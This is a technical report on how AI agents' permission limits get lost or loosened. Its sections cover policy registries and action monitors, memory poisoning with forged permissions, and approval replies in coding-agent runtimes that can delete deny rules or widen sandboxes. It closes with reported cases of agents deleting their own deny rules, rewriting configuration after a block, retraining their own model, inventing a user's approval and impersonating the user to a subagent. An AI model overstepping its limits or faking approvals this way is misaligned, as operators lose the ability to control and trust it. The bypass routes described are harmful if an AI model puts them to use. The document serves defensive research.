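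A lost policy did not necessarily lead to a forbidden action. In a separate test by Santos-Grueiro with five models, the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 runs, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any run. Two differences between the tests may explain the contrast with Chen's 30 per cent. Chen's final request asked for the forbidden action, whereas Santos-Grueiro's was a neutral request such as to finish the task. Santos-Grueiro's tool descriptions also still contained hints of the policy in every run. Losing a limit is thus most dangerous when the task gives the agent a reason to break it, as when the best offer costs €2,000.

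### Registry, manifest and action monitor

Santos-Grueiro's proposed design, ControlCapsule, keeps policies out of the conversation and gives the model a copy. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The operator enters the €500 limit in a registry outside the conversation. The entry has an identifier and records who issued the rule, whom and what it covers, and under which conditions. A supplier's email that calls itself company policy never becomes an entry, because authority depends on where a text came from.
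2. Before each call to the model, the runtime selects every policy that might apply and writes it into a reserved part of the context window.
3. If the policies do not all fit, the runtime fails closed. It can split the task or ask for help, but it may not shorten a policy.
4. The runtime fills the remaining space with ordinary material, which it may summarise.
5. It records in a manifest which policies apply, which ones the model can see and whether each still refers to the right object. An auditor can later check whether the model had the limit in view.
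6. The model proposes a payment of €2,000. The action monitor, ordinary software, compares it with the registry entry and refuses it.

The copy of the limit in the context window helps the model avoid planning purchases it cannot make. The monitor enforces the limit without reading that copy. If a summary elsewhere in the conversation gives the limit as €5,000, the model may try a larger payment, but the monitor still enforces the €500 limit.

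The monitor is necessary even when every policy reaches the model. In a supplementary test, three small open-weight models proposed forbidden actions in 34.5 per cent of runs in which the runtime had repeated the exact policy at the end of the text. The monitor blocked all of these actions, but it can enforce only rules that someone has written in a structured form. This is easy to do for a limit of €500 but not for an instruction such as "use good judgement with new suppliers".

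Much of the benefit comes from the third step. In 48 test cases with little space for policies, a runtime that repeated the applicable policies as best it could went ahead with an incomplete set 25 times. When it also checked that everything fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. The compact version of ControlCapsule never went ahead with an incomplete set, but it stopped in 27 cases, two of them unnecessarily. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no measured advantage for ControlCapsule over exact repetition with a check, and an operator with a few clear limits could reasonably choose the simpler method.

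Users will still type limits into the chat, and a person or program has to move them into a registry. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the runtime attached to every summary. The list kept over 90 per cent of the instructions, and models then chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions. Because the small model reads users' messages and not tool results, a supplier's email can't add an entry directly. But the small model also sees the agent's previous message, to help it interpret replies such as "do that from now on". A steered agent could exploit this by phrasing its message so that a harmless "yes" becomes a lasting permission. The list is also only text for the model to follow, and no monitor enforces it.

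### Planting a false limit or permission

Memory poisoning means planting an entry in an agent's long-term memory to influence a later session. The entry could be a false limit, such as a claim that the company has raised the maximum payment to €5,000. It could also be a false record of permission, such as a note that the finance manager has approved all invoices from a certain supplier.

The delay makes this harder to stop than an ordinary prompt injection. A runtime might withdraw the agent's payment tool while it reads a supplier's email and restore the tool for the next task. If the agent saves a note while reading the email, it may read that note weeks later with the payment tool available. By then the email is no longer in the conversation, and unless the memory records sources, the note looks like any other the agent made.

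The technique is older than the current generation of agents. In 2024 Rehberger showed that text in a document or on a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user, which then carried over into new chats. In MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker sent queries like any other user and needed no direct access to the agent's memory. The agent kept records of those queries, which misled it when it later answered someone else.

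In Chen's 2026 experiments, a forged permission sometimes led models to break a rule that was still in their context. Chen first had the runtime keep an exact copy of each rule and reinsert it after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. When Chen then added a forged notice, in the operator's name, that the rule no longer applied, models broke the rule in 17 per cent of 60 runs. Labelling the genuine rule as the operator's, and as something no message could override, lowered this to 10 per cent. A forged notice that arrived in a tool result and was then summarised worked in only 2 per cent.

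The successful notices were in the recent conversation, not in a memory file, so these rates don't directly measure memory poisoning. But a memory entry also reaches the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell a genuine policy change from a forged one. Chen concludes that the operator needs a channel outside the text. The payment tool has one if it reads the limit from the operator's settings, but it loses that protection if it accepts the agent's claim that someone has already approved a payment.

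### Preferences and authorisations

An agent without memory would be tedious to use, and most of what it remembers is harmless. If the purchasing agent wrongly notes that the office likes recycled paper, it orders the wrong paper. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a rule for choosing between equally valid ways of doing a task. Saving a preference therefore doesn't change the policy. Saving an authorisation widens the policy, because it permits something that the runtime would otherwise refuse.

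A model can therefore infer preferences and store them as ordinary text, provided the user can see and correct them. An authorisation, such as the manager's one-off approval for the printer, needs a more exact record with an expiry date. The runtime should create the record after verifying that the approval came from the manager, keep it where the agent cannot write, and cancel it after the payment. The agent may also note in its memory that the manager approved the printer, but the payment tool should ignore that note.

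The wording of a memory entry does not always show whether it adds a check or removes one. The 15 instructions that Wang and colleagues tested include one to show the user every command before running it and another never to ask for confirmation. Both sound like user preferences, but only the first adds a check, so a runtime can safely accept it from the agent's memory. The second is an authorisation, like a rule that a runtime saves when a user answers "always allow", and it needs the same proof of who granted it.

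Forgetting also has different consequences for limits and permissions. An agent that loses a permission has to ask again, which takes the user a moment. If it loses a prohibition that existed only in its memory, it may go ahead without asking, as Yue's agent apparently did. The runtime should therefore refuse deletions and large payments by default and store the exceptions, so that the agent asks the user again if a record is lost.

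## Approval replies that change the rules

A runtime may require approval before every deletion or large payment, but the operator is not always there to give it, for example when an agent works overnight. Coding agents therefore let other parties answer permission prompts, such as a plugin that vets commands, an approval service that a team shares, or a phone app that relays the prompts. The operator trusts such a party to decide one request at a time. But many prompts also offer an answer such as "yes, and don't ask again", which the runtime turns into a lasting rule. A party that can answer prompts may therefore also be able to change the policy.

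### What a reply can carry

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a call run without a prompt, an ask rule always triggers a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. A deny rule overrides any other rule that matches the same call.

According to Anthropic, a reply that allows a call may also contain updates to the policy. An update can add, remove or replace rules, switch the permission mode, or change which folders the agent may work in. It also specifies whether the change lasts for the session or is saved to a settings file. Anthropic states in its documentation that an "allow" does not override a matching deny rule.

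This promise covers one decision at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent's runtime worked the same way, with a rule denying payments above €500 and an outside service answering its approval prompts. The service approves a €40 paper order, and its reply includes an update that removes the deny rule. A week later, the agent proposes a €2,000 payment. No deny rule matches, so the runtime sends the request to the service, which approves a payment the finance manager had forbidden.

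Fei and colleagues showed that a party answering an approval request could remove an operator's deny rules in Claude Code, including in version 2.1.327, the latest when they wrote in November 2026. That party doesn't need access to the settings file, because the runtime writes the change for it. This makes the runtime a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

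Refusing every update would solve the problem but prevent an operator who answers from a phone from ever choosing "always allow". Fei and colleagues therefore asked how far a party with authority over single calls can safely change the policy. The answer depends on what the runtime records about its rules.

### When nobody records who wrote a rule

As before, M(R) is the denied set of a policy R, meaning the set of actions that R refuses. If the company has one deny rule for payments above €500 and another for payments to unknown suppliers, M(R) contains every payment that is above €500 or goes to an unknown supplier. Ask rules add nothing to M(R), because the party that answers the prompts can approve the calls itself.

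An update u is a function that turns one policy into another, so u(R) is the policy after the change. A filter in the runtime decides whether to apply it. If the operator's original policy is R₀ and a reply at step t carries the update uₜ, then

Rₜ₊₁ = uₜ(Rₜ) if the filter accepts the update, and Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ if it refuses.

The operator's restrictions survive if M(Rₜ) ⊇ M(R₀) at every step. A runtime that does not record who wrote each rule can guarantee this only by accepting an update when

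M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R),

where R is the current policy. In other words, everything that the runtime refused before the update, it must still refuse afterwards.

It is easy to see that the condition is sufficient:

1. At the start, the denied set is M(R₀).
2. An accepted update can only keep the denied set as it is or enlarge it, and a refused update changes nothing.
3. After any number of steps, the denied set therefore still contains M(R₀).

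The condition is also necessary. Suppose a filter breaks it once:

1. At some policy R, the filter accepts an update after which an action a is no longer denied, although R denied it.
2. Another operator could have started with exactly the policy R, having written every rule in it.
3. The filter has the same information in both cases, namely R and the update, so it accepts the update there too.
4. That operator had denied a, and the runtime now permits it.

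A more sophisticated filter cannot avoid this, because the information it would need does not exist. The runtime has to treat every rule as the operator's, so a plugin can never undo a restriction that it added itself.

Some filters examine only the update, not the current policy, so they must reject any update that would violate the condition under some possible policy. Claude Code has nine types of rule update, since a reply can add, remove or replace rules of three kinds. Only two of them, removing deny rules and replacing the list of deny rules, can shrink the set of calls that its permission check denies. A replacement drops every deny rule that the new list omits, even though it may look like a restriction. When Fei and colleagues tried all nine types, the set of refused calls shrank in exactly these two cases.

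A filter that also reads the current policy can accept more updates. For example, it can let a party remove a ban on payments above €1,000 if a ban on payments above €500 remains. This comparison is simple for numbers but can be hard for text patterns, in which wildcards stand for any character or any string. A program can compare patterns quickly if they use only one kind of wildcard, but with two or more kinds the problem is coNP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Claude Code's file path rules use three kinds. A practical filter can instead require each deleted rule to be covered by a single remaining rule. This refuses some harmless updates but does not accept harmful ones.

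The filter also has to compare rules only with others that last equally long. If a reply deletes a deny rule from a settings file while an identical rule exists for the current session only, the restriction disappears when the session ends. Fei and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs in which several parties sent random updates. A filter that read the rules but ignored how long they last lost one of the operator's restrictions in 238 of those runs.

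The denied set does not include calls that trigger a prompt. An update that lets file edits run without asking removes nothing from that set, but if the operator is the one answering prompts in the next session, they will no longer be asked about those edits. To preserve these prompts too, the runtime needs a stricter condition. An update saved to a settings file must not make the outcome of any call less strict, where the outcomes from least to most strict are allow, prompt, and deny.

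### What a record of authors adds

If the runtime labels each rule with its author, a party can remove its own restrictions without touching anyone else's. The obvious way to use the labels does not work, however. A designer might let a party lift a restriction whenever, at that moment, only that party's rules impose it. Suppose the operator's rule X forbids payments above €500 and a budgeting plugin has permission to send updates:

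| The plugin's update | Rules afterwards under the obvious check | Why the obvious check accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Add X′, a copy of X | X and X′ | It only adds a restriction |
| Delete X | X′ | X′ still forbids the same payments, so nothing becomes permitted |
| Delete X′ | None | Only the plugin's own rule forbids the payments |

Each update passes the check, but by the end the operator's limit is gone. The error occurred at the deletion of X, when the check treated the plugin's copy as a substitute for the operator's rule even though the plugin can withdraw that copy later.

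The runtime should instead look at each author's rules separately. Let R_c be the rules in R that author c wrote. When party e sends an update u, the runtime accepts it only if

M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every author c other than e.

Under this condition, the plugin can still add X′, but it cannot delete X, because deleting X would make the operator's own rules deny less. If the plugin deletes X′, X still applies.

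The operator does not change its rules through replies, and no other party may reduce what those rules deny. A deny rule applies no matter who wrote it, so the whole policy always denies at least what the operator's rules deny. A party can lift any restriction that only its own rules impose, because deleting those rules does not change what any other author's rules deny.

The runtime can accept an update without comparing patterns if every rule that the update deletes or replaces carries the sender's label. This check refuses a few harmless edits to other authors' rules, but in Fei and colleagues' simulation it was about a hundred times faster than comparing what the rules deny.

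Each party that needs protection from the others must have its own label. A runtime that records only whether a rule is the operator's protects the operator, but one plugin can still delete restrictions that a security plugin added. This is because both plugins' rules carry the same label, so a filter that lets a plugin remove its own rules also lets it remove the other's.

Recording who added each rule also matters when someone uninstalls a plugin. Gemini CLI labels each rule from an extension with the extension's name, and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Claude Code stores each rule as plain text without an author, so if it tried to clean up after a plugin, it could delete an identical rule that the operator had written. The file also doesn't record who removed a rule. In one comparison, deleting a rule through an approval reply and deleting it with a local script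 left identical settings, and the session logs had the same fields.

### "Always" answers and the ranking of rules

Some runtimes don't let an approval reply include rule updates, but they write and save a rule themselves when the reply is "always". Whether that rule can cancel one of the operator's deny rules depends on how much it covers and how it ranks against the deny rule.

When a person answers "always" to an approval prompt, the saved rule often covers more than the call shown. Answering "always" to a command that lists a code repository's labels, for example, may allow every command of the same program. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's prompt offers to save a rule only if it can show everything the rule would allow. This helps a person who reads the prompt, but it does not stop a party that wants the wider permission.

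Let c be the call that the prompt concerns, g(c) the set of calls that the saved rule allows, π the rank of that rule, and D the set of ranks of the operator's deny rules. The highest-ranked matching rule decides, and a deny rule wins a tie. Saving answers is then safe for every possible operator policy only if

π ≤ min D or g(c) = {c}.

A rule saved from an approval reply must not outrank any deny rule unless it covers only the call in the prompt. If it outranks no deny rule, every call that a deny rule blocked before stays blocked. If it covers only the call in the prompt, it cannot affect a denied call, because the runtime never asks about calls that the policy already denies. But if it outranks a deny rule and also covers another call, the operator may have denied that other call, in which case the saved rule now permits it.

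Gemini CLI allows a precise test of this condition. Google's *Policy engine* gives the rank of a rule as

rank = tier number + priority / 1000.

If the user has enabled saving across sessions, Gemini CLI stores an "always" answer as a user rule that applies to every command of the same program. The rule's rank is 4.950, which combines the tier number for user rules, 4, with a priority of 950. Administrators' rules have tier number 5, and priorities range from 0 to 999.

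Fei and colleagues predicted that a saved answer would therefore cancel a user's deny rule with a priority of up to 949, but not one at 950 or above. They recorded the prediction before running the test. The operator denied pushes, which send code changes to a server through Git, and the answering party said "always" to a harmless Git command. The agent then tried to push:

| Priority of the deny rule | Rank | Pushes that ran, out of six |
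|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 500 and 900 | 4.000 to 4.900 | 6 at each priority |
| 949 | 4.949 | 6 |
| 950 | 4.950 | 0 |
| 951 and 999 | 4.951 and 4.999 | 0 at each priority |

The switch occurred exactly where the theory predicted. A deny rule in the administrator's tier stayed in force, as did the user's deny rule when the reply lasted only for the session.

This can go wrong even when nobody has bad intentions. An operator who answers "always" to a harmless Git command cancels their own ban on pushing if the ban's priority is too low. A new user is likely to choose a low priority, since the deny rule in Google's quick-start example has a priority of 100.

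Other coding agents resolve conflicts between rules differently. Version 1.19 of OpenCode, an open-source agent, applied the last matching rule and placed saved answers after the operator's rules, so an "always" answer let a denied command run in all six test runs. An answer for one call never did. In version 2, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule still applies among the configured rules, but saved approvals never override a configured deny. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies the strictest matching rule, so a command that the operator had forbidden stayed forbidden.

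Simulations gave the same pattern. When the runtime saved a rule for every command with the same first word as the approved one, the operator lost a restriction in about half of 5,000 random runs, whether precedence went to the last matching rule or was set by numerical priorities. The operator lost no restrictions when deny rules always took precedence, or when the saved rule covered only the call shown in the approval prompt.

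### Why a sandbox counts as a second reader

More than one check may use a policy's rules to decide what to refuse. If a sandbox takes its limits from the same rules as the permission check, the two may interpret a change to those rules differently.

Claude Code merges the paths and domains in permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. A user might allow the agent to fetch pages from a website and save that answer as a rule. In the permission check, the new rule leaves every existing denial in place, because deny rules take precedence. But it also adds the site to the sandbox's list of websites that shell commands may contact, so the sandbox no longer stops those commands from sending data there.

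M(R) therefore has to include what each reader refuses, with every action tagged by its reader. The condition M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R) then rules out the new allow rule, because the rule makes the sandbox refuse less than before. A filter that protects only deny rules misses this change. In the 20,000 simulated runs, it kept all the permission check's restrictions but lost one of the sandbox's in more than a third of them.

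Codex has the same complication. OpenAI's *Rules* defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, so saving approval for a command also lets it run outside the sandbox. Fei and colleagues saved an approval for a program that runs Python code. In all six runs, a later Python command then ran outside the sandbox, where it could write to files outside the project and use the network. When the client approved the same command just once, it stayed inside the sandbox every time.

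Once Gemini CLI has saved an approval for a shell command, it also allows that command's later requests for network access without prompting the user.

Recording who wrote each rule does not help when the sandbox uses the allow rules as its allowlist. Once any party adds a website, the sandbox lets commands contact it, whatever the other parties' rules are. The runtime has to refuse the addition or take the sandbox's list from a place that approval replies cannot change.

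### Predictions for thirteen designs

According to Fei and colleagues, three facts about a design determine whether the operator's restrictions survive: what another party may change, how each reader combines matching rules, and whether the runtime records authors. For saved answers, the way of combining rules includes their ranking.

To test this, they read the source code of fourteen agent runtimes. Five let only the operator answer prompts. From the other nine they took the designs in which another party could change something that later decisions depend on, and they added Progent, which accepts narrowings automatically. This gave thirteen designs in ten systems:

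| Design | What another party can change | Do the operator's restrictions survive? | Prediction recorded before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default replies | Any rule outside the administrator's settings | No | |
| Claude Code, administrator's settings | Nothing | Yes | |
| Claude Code, unused session-only mode | Additions for one session | Yes | |
| Gemini CLI, extensions | Their own deny and ask rules | Yes | Yes |
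| Progent, policy model | Narrowings, without approval | Yes | |
| Goose, connected application | The permission level of a tool | No | Yes |
| Copilot SDK, host application | The list of denials | No | |
| VS Code agent, saved answers | Allow rules; deny wins | Yes | |
| Codex, saved answers | Allow rules; the strictest wins | In the permission check, but not in the sandbox | Yes |
| OpenCode 1.19, saved answers | Allow rules; the last match wins | No | Yes |
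| Gemini CLI, saved answers | Allow rules with priority 950 | Not those with a lower rank | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, plugins | The approval procedure itself | No | |
| Koishi, plugins | The permission check itself | No | |

The Copilot SDK is a kit for building GitHub's agent into other applications, DeepSeek Harness is DeepSeek's runtime for agents, and Koishi is a framework for chatbots. In DeepSeek Harness and Koishi, a plugin could replace the software that decides on requests. A request that the runtime had refused before the plugin loaded was granted afterwards, and was still granted after the plugin stopped.

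The predictions matched all thirteen outcomes. Fei and colleagues ran nine of the designs, mostly with a script in place of the model so that every run made the same calls. They also ran OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and got the same results. For the remaining four designs, they compared the prediction with the source code or a model of the policy.

All thirteen predictions were correct, but this is only limited evidence because the team had read the code before making them. Anyone who knows exactly how a runtime combines its rules can often work out what will happen without a theorem. The five predictions recorded in advance are better evidence, especially the one for Gemini CLI, which gave an exact number that could easily have been wrong. The proofs do not depend on these tests, but the tests add evidence that the formal description fits real software.

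Fei and colleagues selected designs in which another party could change something, so they were more likely to find failures. The eight designs that lose at least one restriction therefore do not show how common the problem is among agents in general.

### Who sends rule changes in practice

Two surveys give a better idea of how many tools use this power. In October 2026, Fei and colleagues searched for tools that let a phone, web page or chat answer Claude Code's prompts. They read the code of 70, including Anthropic's own Remote Control and all the open-source tools they found above a popularity threshold:

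| What the remote side can send | Tools |
|---|---|
| Rule updates that it writes itself, including removals of deny rules | 5 |
| A choice among updates that the runtime or the relay proposes | 25 |
| Only a decision | 37 |
| Unclear from the code | 3 |

Remote Control is one of the five, and the other four together have more than 40,000 GitHub stars. The tool counts show what the tools can pass on and are not evidence that anyone has misused them. Most of the tools, including the 25 that offer a choice of proposed updates, work without letting the remote side write its own rules.

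The other survey covered 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace. A hook is a small program that the runtime calls at certain moments, and 253 of the plugins had one that can answer a prompt. Only two of these plugins sent policy updates, and both chose among updates that Claude Code had suggested. In the tests, such suggested updates changed the permission mode or the working folders for one session.

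The surveys found few plugins and relays that use this power, which suggests that a runtime can remove most of it with little disruption. They do not cover companies' internal tools, where custom approval services may well be more common.

### The repair and what it costs

In Claude Code, replies arrive by several routes and pass through different checks, but all of them reach one shared step that applies and saves the updates. Fei and colleagues put their repair there, so that it also covers any route that Anthropic adds later. Because Claude Code keeps no record of authors, the repair has to follow the condition for runtimes without one:

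- It refuses updates that remove or replace deny rules.
- It refuses to save new allow rules that the sandbox reads. A runtime may still accept them for the current session, because Claude Code's sandbox ignores session rules.
- It accepts other allow rules, which can't override a deny rule and don't affect the sandbox.

If an update fails the check, the runtime refuses the whole reply, including the approval, because a party that sent "allow, with this change" has not agreed to the call without the change. Depending on the route, the call then fails with an error or the question goes to the operator.

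The researchers added the repair to local copies of two Claude Code versions. The operator's rules and the sandbox's limits stayed in place in all 42 runs designed to remove them, and ordinary "always allow" answers still worked. Both marketplace plugins that send updates would also keep working.

The simulation also compared the repair's condition with other filters. Claude Code's existing filter lost one of the operator's restrictions in more than half of the 20,000 runs. Four filters lost none: one that examined only the update, one that also read the current rules, and two that used authorship records. The filter that read the rules accepted the most updates, but only the two with authorship records let a party lift its own restrictions. Every filter decided within 1.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave out the check.

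Operators lose some convenience. An operator who approves a website with "always" from a phone may have to approve it again in the next session, because the saved rule would also widen the sandbox. An unattended agent may stop when the runtime refuses a reply. The repair also protects denials but not prompts, because a reply can still save a more permissive mode. Operators who want to keep future prompts need the stricter condition, which limits such changes to one session. Under that condition, even a genuine "always allow" expires unless the runtime can prove that the operator gave it.

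Until a runtime has such a filter, operators can keep their deny rules in administrator-owned settings, which no reply can change.

### What the proofs take for granted

Fei and colleagues trust the runtime, the operating system and the administrator. Their filter also has to handle every change to the policy, and the parties named in the record of who wrote each rule must not be able to change that record. An agent that can edit the settings file directly, as Copilot and Kiro once allowed, bypasses the filter. A plugin that can relabel its rules as the operator's, or the operator's as its own, defeats the authorship check.

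Prompt injection of the model is outside their threat model. They assume the model may request anything, and rely on the operator's rules to decide which calls run. The results therefore concern whether the €500 limit is still in place when a call arrives. They don't show whether an attacker can steer the model into a harmful call that the rules permit, such as a €450 payment to a fraudulent supplier.

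The proofs do not depend on who answers the prompts, so they should also apply when a language model does. If a steered model can attach updates to its replies, it controls the limit, even if the agent cannot write to any settings file. A model that can only return "allow" or "deny" can still make a bad decision, but it cannot change the rules for the next one.

The denied set also contains only what the rules match, which may be less than the operator intended. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form in which Claude usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. A command that runs the same program in another form may not match the rule. Preserving M(R) also preserves this gap, and the operator needs a sandbox to close it.

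A rule can also fail without being changed if the runtime lets something overrule it. In Claude Code, add-ons called mods can approve calls themselves. According to Anthropic, a deny rule normally still overrides a mod's approval on machines with administrator-managed settings or in sessions with a company login. Without either, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, even though the rule is unchanged in the settings file.

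## Agents that loosen their limits without being attacked

An agent that can change its own settings when an attacker steers it can also change them during ordinary work. In several documented cases, people wanted something legitimate, such as publishing a code change or repairing an application, and the agent loosened a limit in the process. The evidence varies in quality, from individual accounts to reports that others could reproduce and measured rates published by Anthropic.

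### Claude Code's deny rules

In November 2025 a user reported on GitHub that Claude Code could edit its own permission rules. Bosch writes in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* that the user tried making the settings file read-only, giving it to the administrator account, switching on the sandbox and adding deny rules, but the agent got past all of them. Anthropic closed the report. A second user reproduced the behaviour in January 2026 on a different operating system. Both users were deliberately testing the permission system, so their reports are good evidence that the runtime did not protect its rules at the time, but they don't show how often an agent would change the rules unprompted.

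Bosch's own case happened during routine work. Bosch had blocked pushes to review every code change before it left the computer. When changes to two projects were ready, Claude Code told Bosch to approve the pushes when prompted, but no prompt appeared, because a deny rule blocks a call without prompting. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "even if temporarily", and added, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". Claude Code deleted two deny rules from Bosch's personal settings, saying Bosch would now get prompts instead. It immediately ran both pushes and offered to restore the rules.

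Bosch points out that the message could be either asking how to grant full permission or telling the agent to grant it. The second reading is at least as natural as the first, so this is a weak example of an agent exceeding its instructions. Claude Code could still have asked which one Bosch meant, or explained the permissions dialog, where users can remove a rule themselves. Removing a rule now takes effect from the agent's next tool call.

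Bosch had originally set up the deny rules by asking Claude Code to write them. This is convenient, but it requires the agent to have write access to the settings, and the runtime then lets it delete rules as well as add them. Requiring user approval only for deletions would keep most of the convenience.

### A request to run unattended

In *How My AI Agent Hacked Its Own Permissions*, a developer describes an agent that proposed weekly updates to a CV. The agent started with no permission to run commands, and the developer gradually allowed it a few for managing project files. Later, the developer asked it to configure its own environment so that the job could run every week without asking for permission.

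The agent first tried to change its permissions directly, but the runtime blocked the change because the agent was not authorised to modify the configuration. The agent then rewrote the configuration with file commands that the developer had already allowed, giving itself the permissions it needed.

The request clearly called for a change of permissions, so the developer got roughly the intended result. But the developer had not agreed to the method the agent used, and the runtime had just refused the direct method. The account is a single anecdote that includes no transcript and doesn't name the model, so it shows how this can happen but not how often.

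### An agent that retrained its own model

Some limits are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model may have learned to refuse certain requests, and an agent that can change the weights can change that refusal.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which one open-weight model ran both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into a query language that the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training tools, the model's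 weights and the means to deploy a new version.

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem. Although nobody had asked it to train or deploy anything, it fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the result. From then on, the application and all future runs of the agent used the retrained model.

Nobody had forbidden the retraining either, so the agent did not break a stated limit. The danger is that retraining can have other effects. Irregular showed that an update of this kind could remove a learned refusal, and that an updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source. Both changes affected every service that used the model. A team might have authorised training and deployment as separate engineering tasks without ever deciding that the agent could replace its own model.

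Irregular varied the conditions, which makes this better evidence than an anecdote. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they completed the full update less reliably. But the set-up favoured retraining, since the model had never seen the invented language and everything needed to teach it was available.

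### Rates from Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that automated monitoring of the company's own use found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions to achieve some version of a user's goal in less than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is one response from the model, so a long task contains many. In less than 0.001 per cent of completions, the model prepared to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, although it was itself running in auto mode.

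Several of the individual cases involve values that the model could supply:

- **An invented approval.** A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting an approval that the user had never written.
- **A false identity.** A subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started another subagent with a message in the user's name, which claimed that the user had written the comments. The user had only said "post".
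- **A counter.** Someone asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user had praised it, invented the user's name, and reset the count.

Anthropic groups the counter with erratic behaviour, separately from attempts to get round restrictions. But if a runtime used such a count to decide when to stop an unattended agent, the agent could mistakenly keep itself running.

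In other cases, the protections were not working properly. When a faulty security check blocked all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, the model rewrote one so that the check would not recognise it. During an outage of auto mode's classifier, a near-final version of the model created a reusable skill for running commands in future outages.

Auto mode blocked the message in the user's name, the rewritten command and an attempt to start an agent without permission checks. Anthropic mentions no block for the invented approval. In that case, the check required only text as evidence, and the model could write that text itself.

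Anthropic also reports a rate of less than 0.01 per cent for Claude Opus 5, comparable to Mythos 5's, and thinks Fable 5.1's rate is probably lower than Mythos 5's. These rates count only what the monitoring detected. They come from Anthropic's internal traffic, including evaluations, so another company's rate could be higher or lower.

### Why an agent would do this

The request may have implied permission to change the limit. Or the model may have mistaken the limit for an ordinary obstacle, like a missing file or a crashed program, and worked around it. Training may also have rewarded finishing the task regardless of what was in the way. That would explain where the habit came from, so it can be true along with either of the other explanations.

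Bosch's case fits the first explanation well, since the message mentioned full permission. The invented approval does not fit it well, because the model would have had no need to make up a quotation if the user's request had already covered the deletion. In the code review case, the model's reasoning included the statement that the new message "may be treated as the user's instruction", which suggests an attempt to satisfy the check rather than a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

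The faulty security check and the classifier outage fit the second explanation, because those protections really were broken. A human engineer might have worked around them too. Anthropic's behavioural tests also give this explanation some support. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass approval gates, but slightly less likely to probe its boundaries without a task-related reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to solve tasks and does not seek more control for its own sake.

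Models sometimes try to get past a limit even when they don't mistake it for a fault. Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5 and found signs that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that was blocked from launching a process with elevated permissions, acknowledged that the block was appropriate, and still tried again. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that models doing office tasks often went ahead after recognising a danger.

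Training can reward a model for getting past a barrier. Some of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 began at a login screen, and the model had no password. It could earn a reward by guessing common passwords or by taking more drastic steps, such as creating new access keys. When Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks of this kind, every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious measures in around 20 per cent of runs. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments rewarded such shortcuts or left them available, and Anthropic removed those environments from future training until it could improve them.

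Every model guessed every time, so this test can't show how often a model would have guessed without such training. The test was also about passwords, and a habit of guessing them may not carry over to editing permission rules.

A controlled test could separate the explanations. It would give an agent a task that a deny rule blocks, leave the settings writable, and change one condition at a time:

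| Change to the test | If the request implied permission | If the model took the limit for a fault | If training rewarded finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says nothing about permissions | The edits stop | The edits continue | The edits continue |
| The refusal explains that the operator set the limit on purpose | Little change | The edits stop | The edits continue |
| The model trains without rewards for getting past barriers | Little change | Little change | The edits become rarer |

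The third condition is the hardest for outsiders to test, because only a laboratory can train two otherwise identical models. Anthropic's removal of the faulty environments is a rough version of this test. But the company also added training that discourages such shortcuts, so if a later model had a lower rate, it would be unclear which change had worked.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If the request is the cause, the agent should ask before it changes a permission. If the model mistakes limits for faults, clearer refusal messages would help and take almost no effort to write. If training is the cause, operators can do little about it. In all three cases, a limit stays in place if it is stored where the agent cannot write to it.

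### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models are less prone to overstepping their limits. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe incidents Anthropic observed with the model involved earlier versions, which predated some of its most effective training interventions. Even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than previous models, and tries to reach resources outside its sandbox significantly less often than Mythos 5.

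The improvement is uneven, though. Mythos 5.1 bypassed approval gates slightly more often than Opus 5 did. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic called the final Mythos Preview "greatly improved" but did not consider reckless behaviour completely absent. The most worrying behaviour had also appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review meant to catch it. Anthropic's simulated sessions have limited coverage of very long tasks and of tasks that an agent cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. The system card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on impossible tasks, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

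A low rate can still produce incidents if the agent runs often enough. If p is the chance of an incident in one completion, the chance of at least one in n completions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

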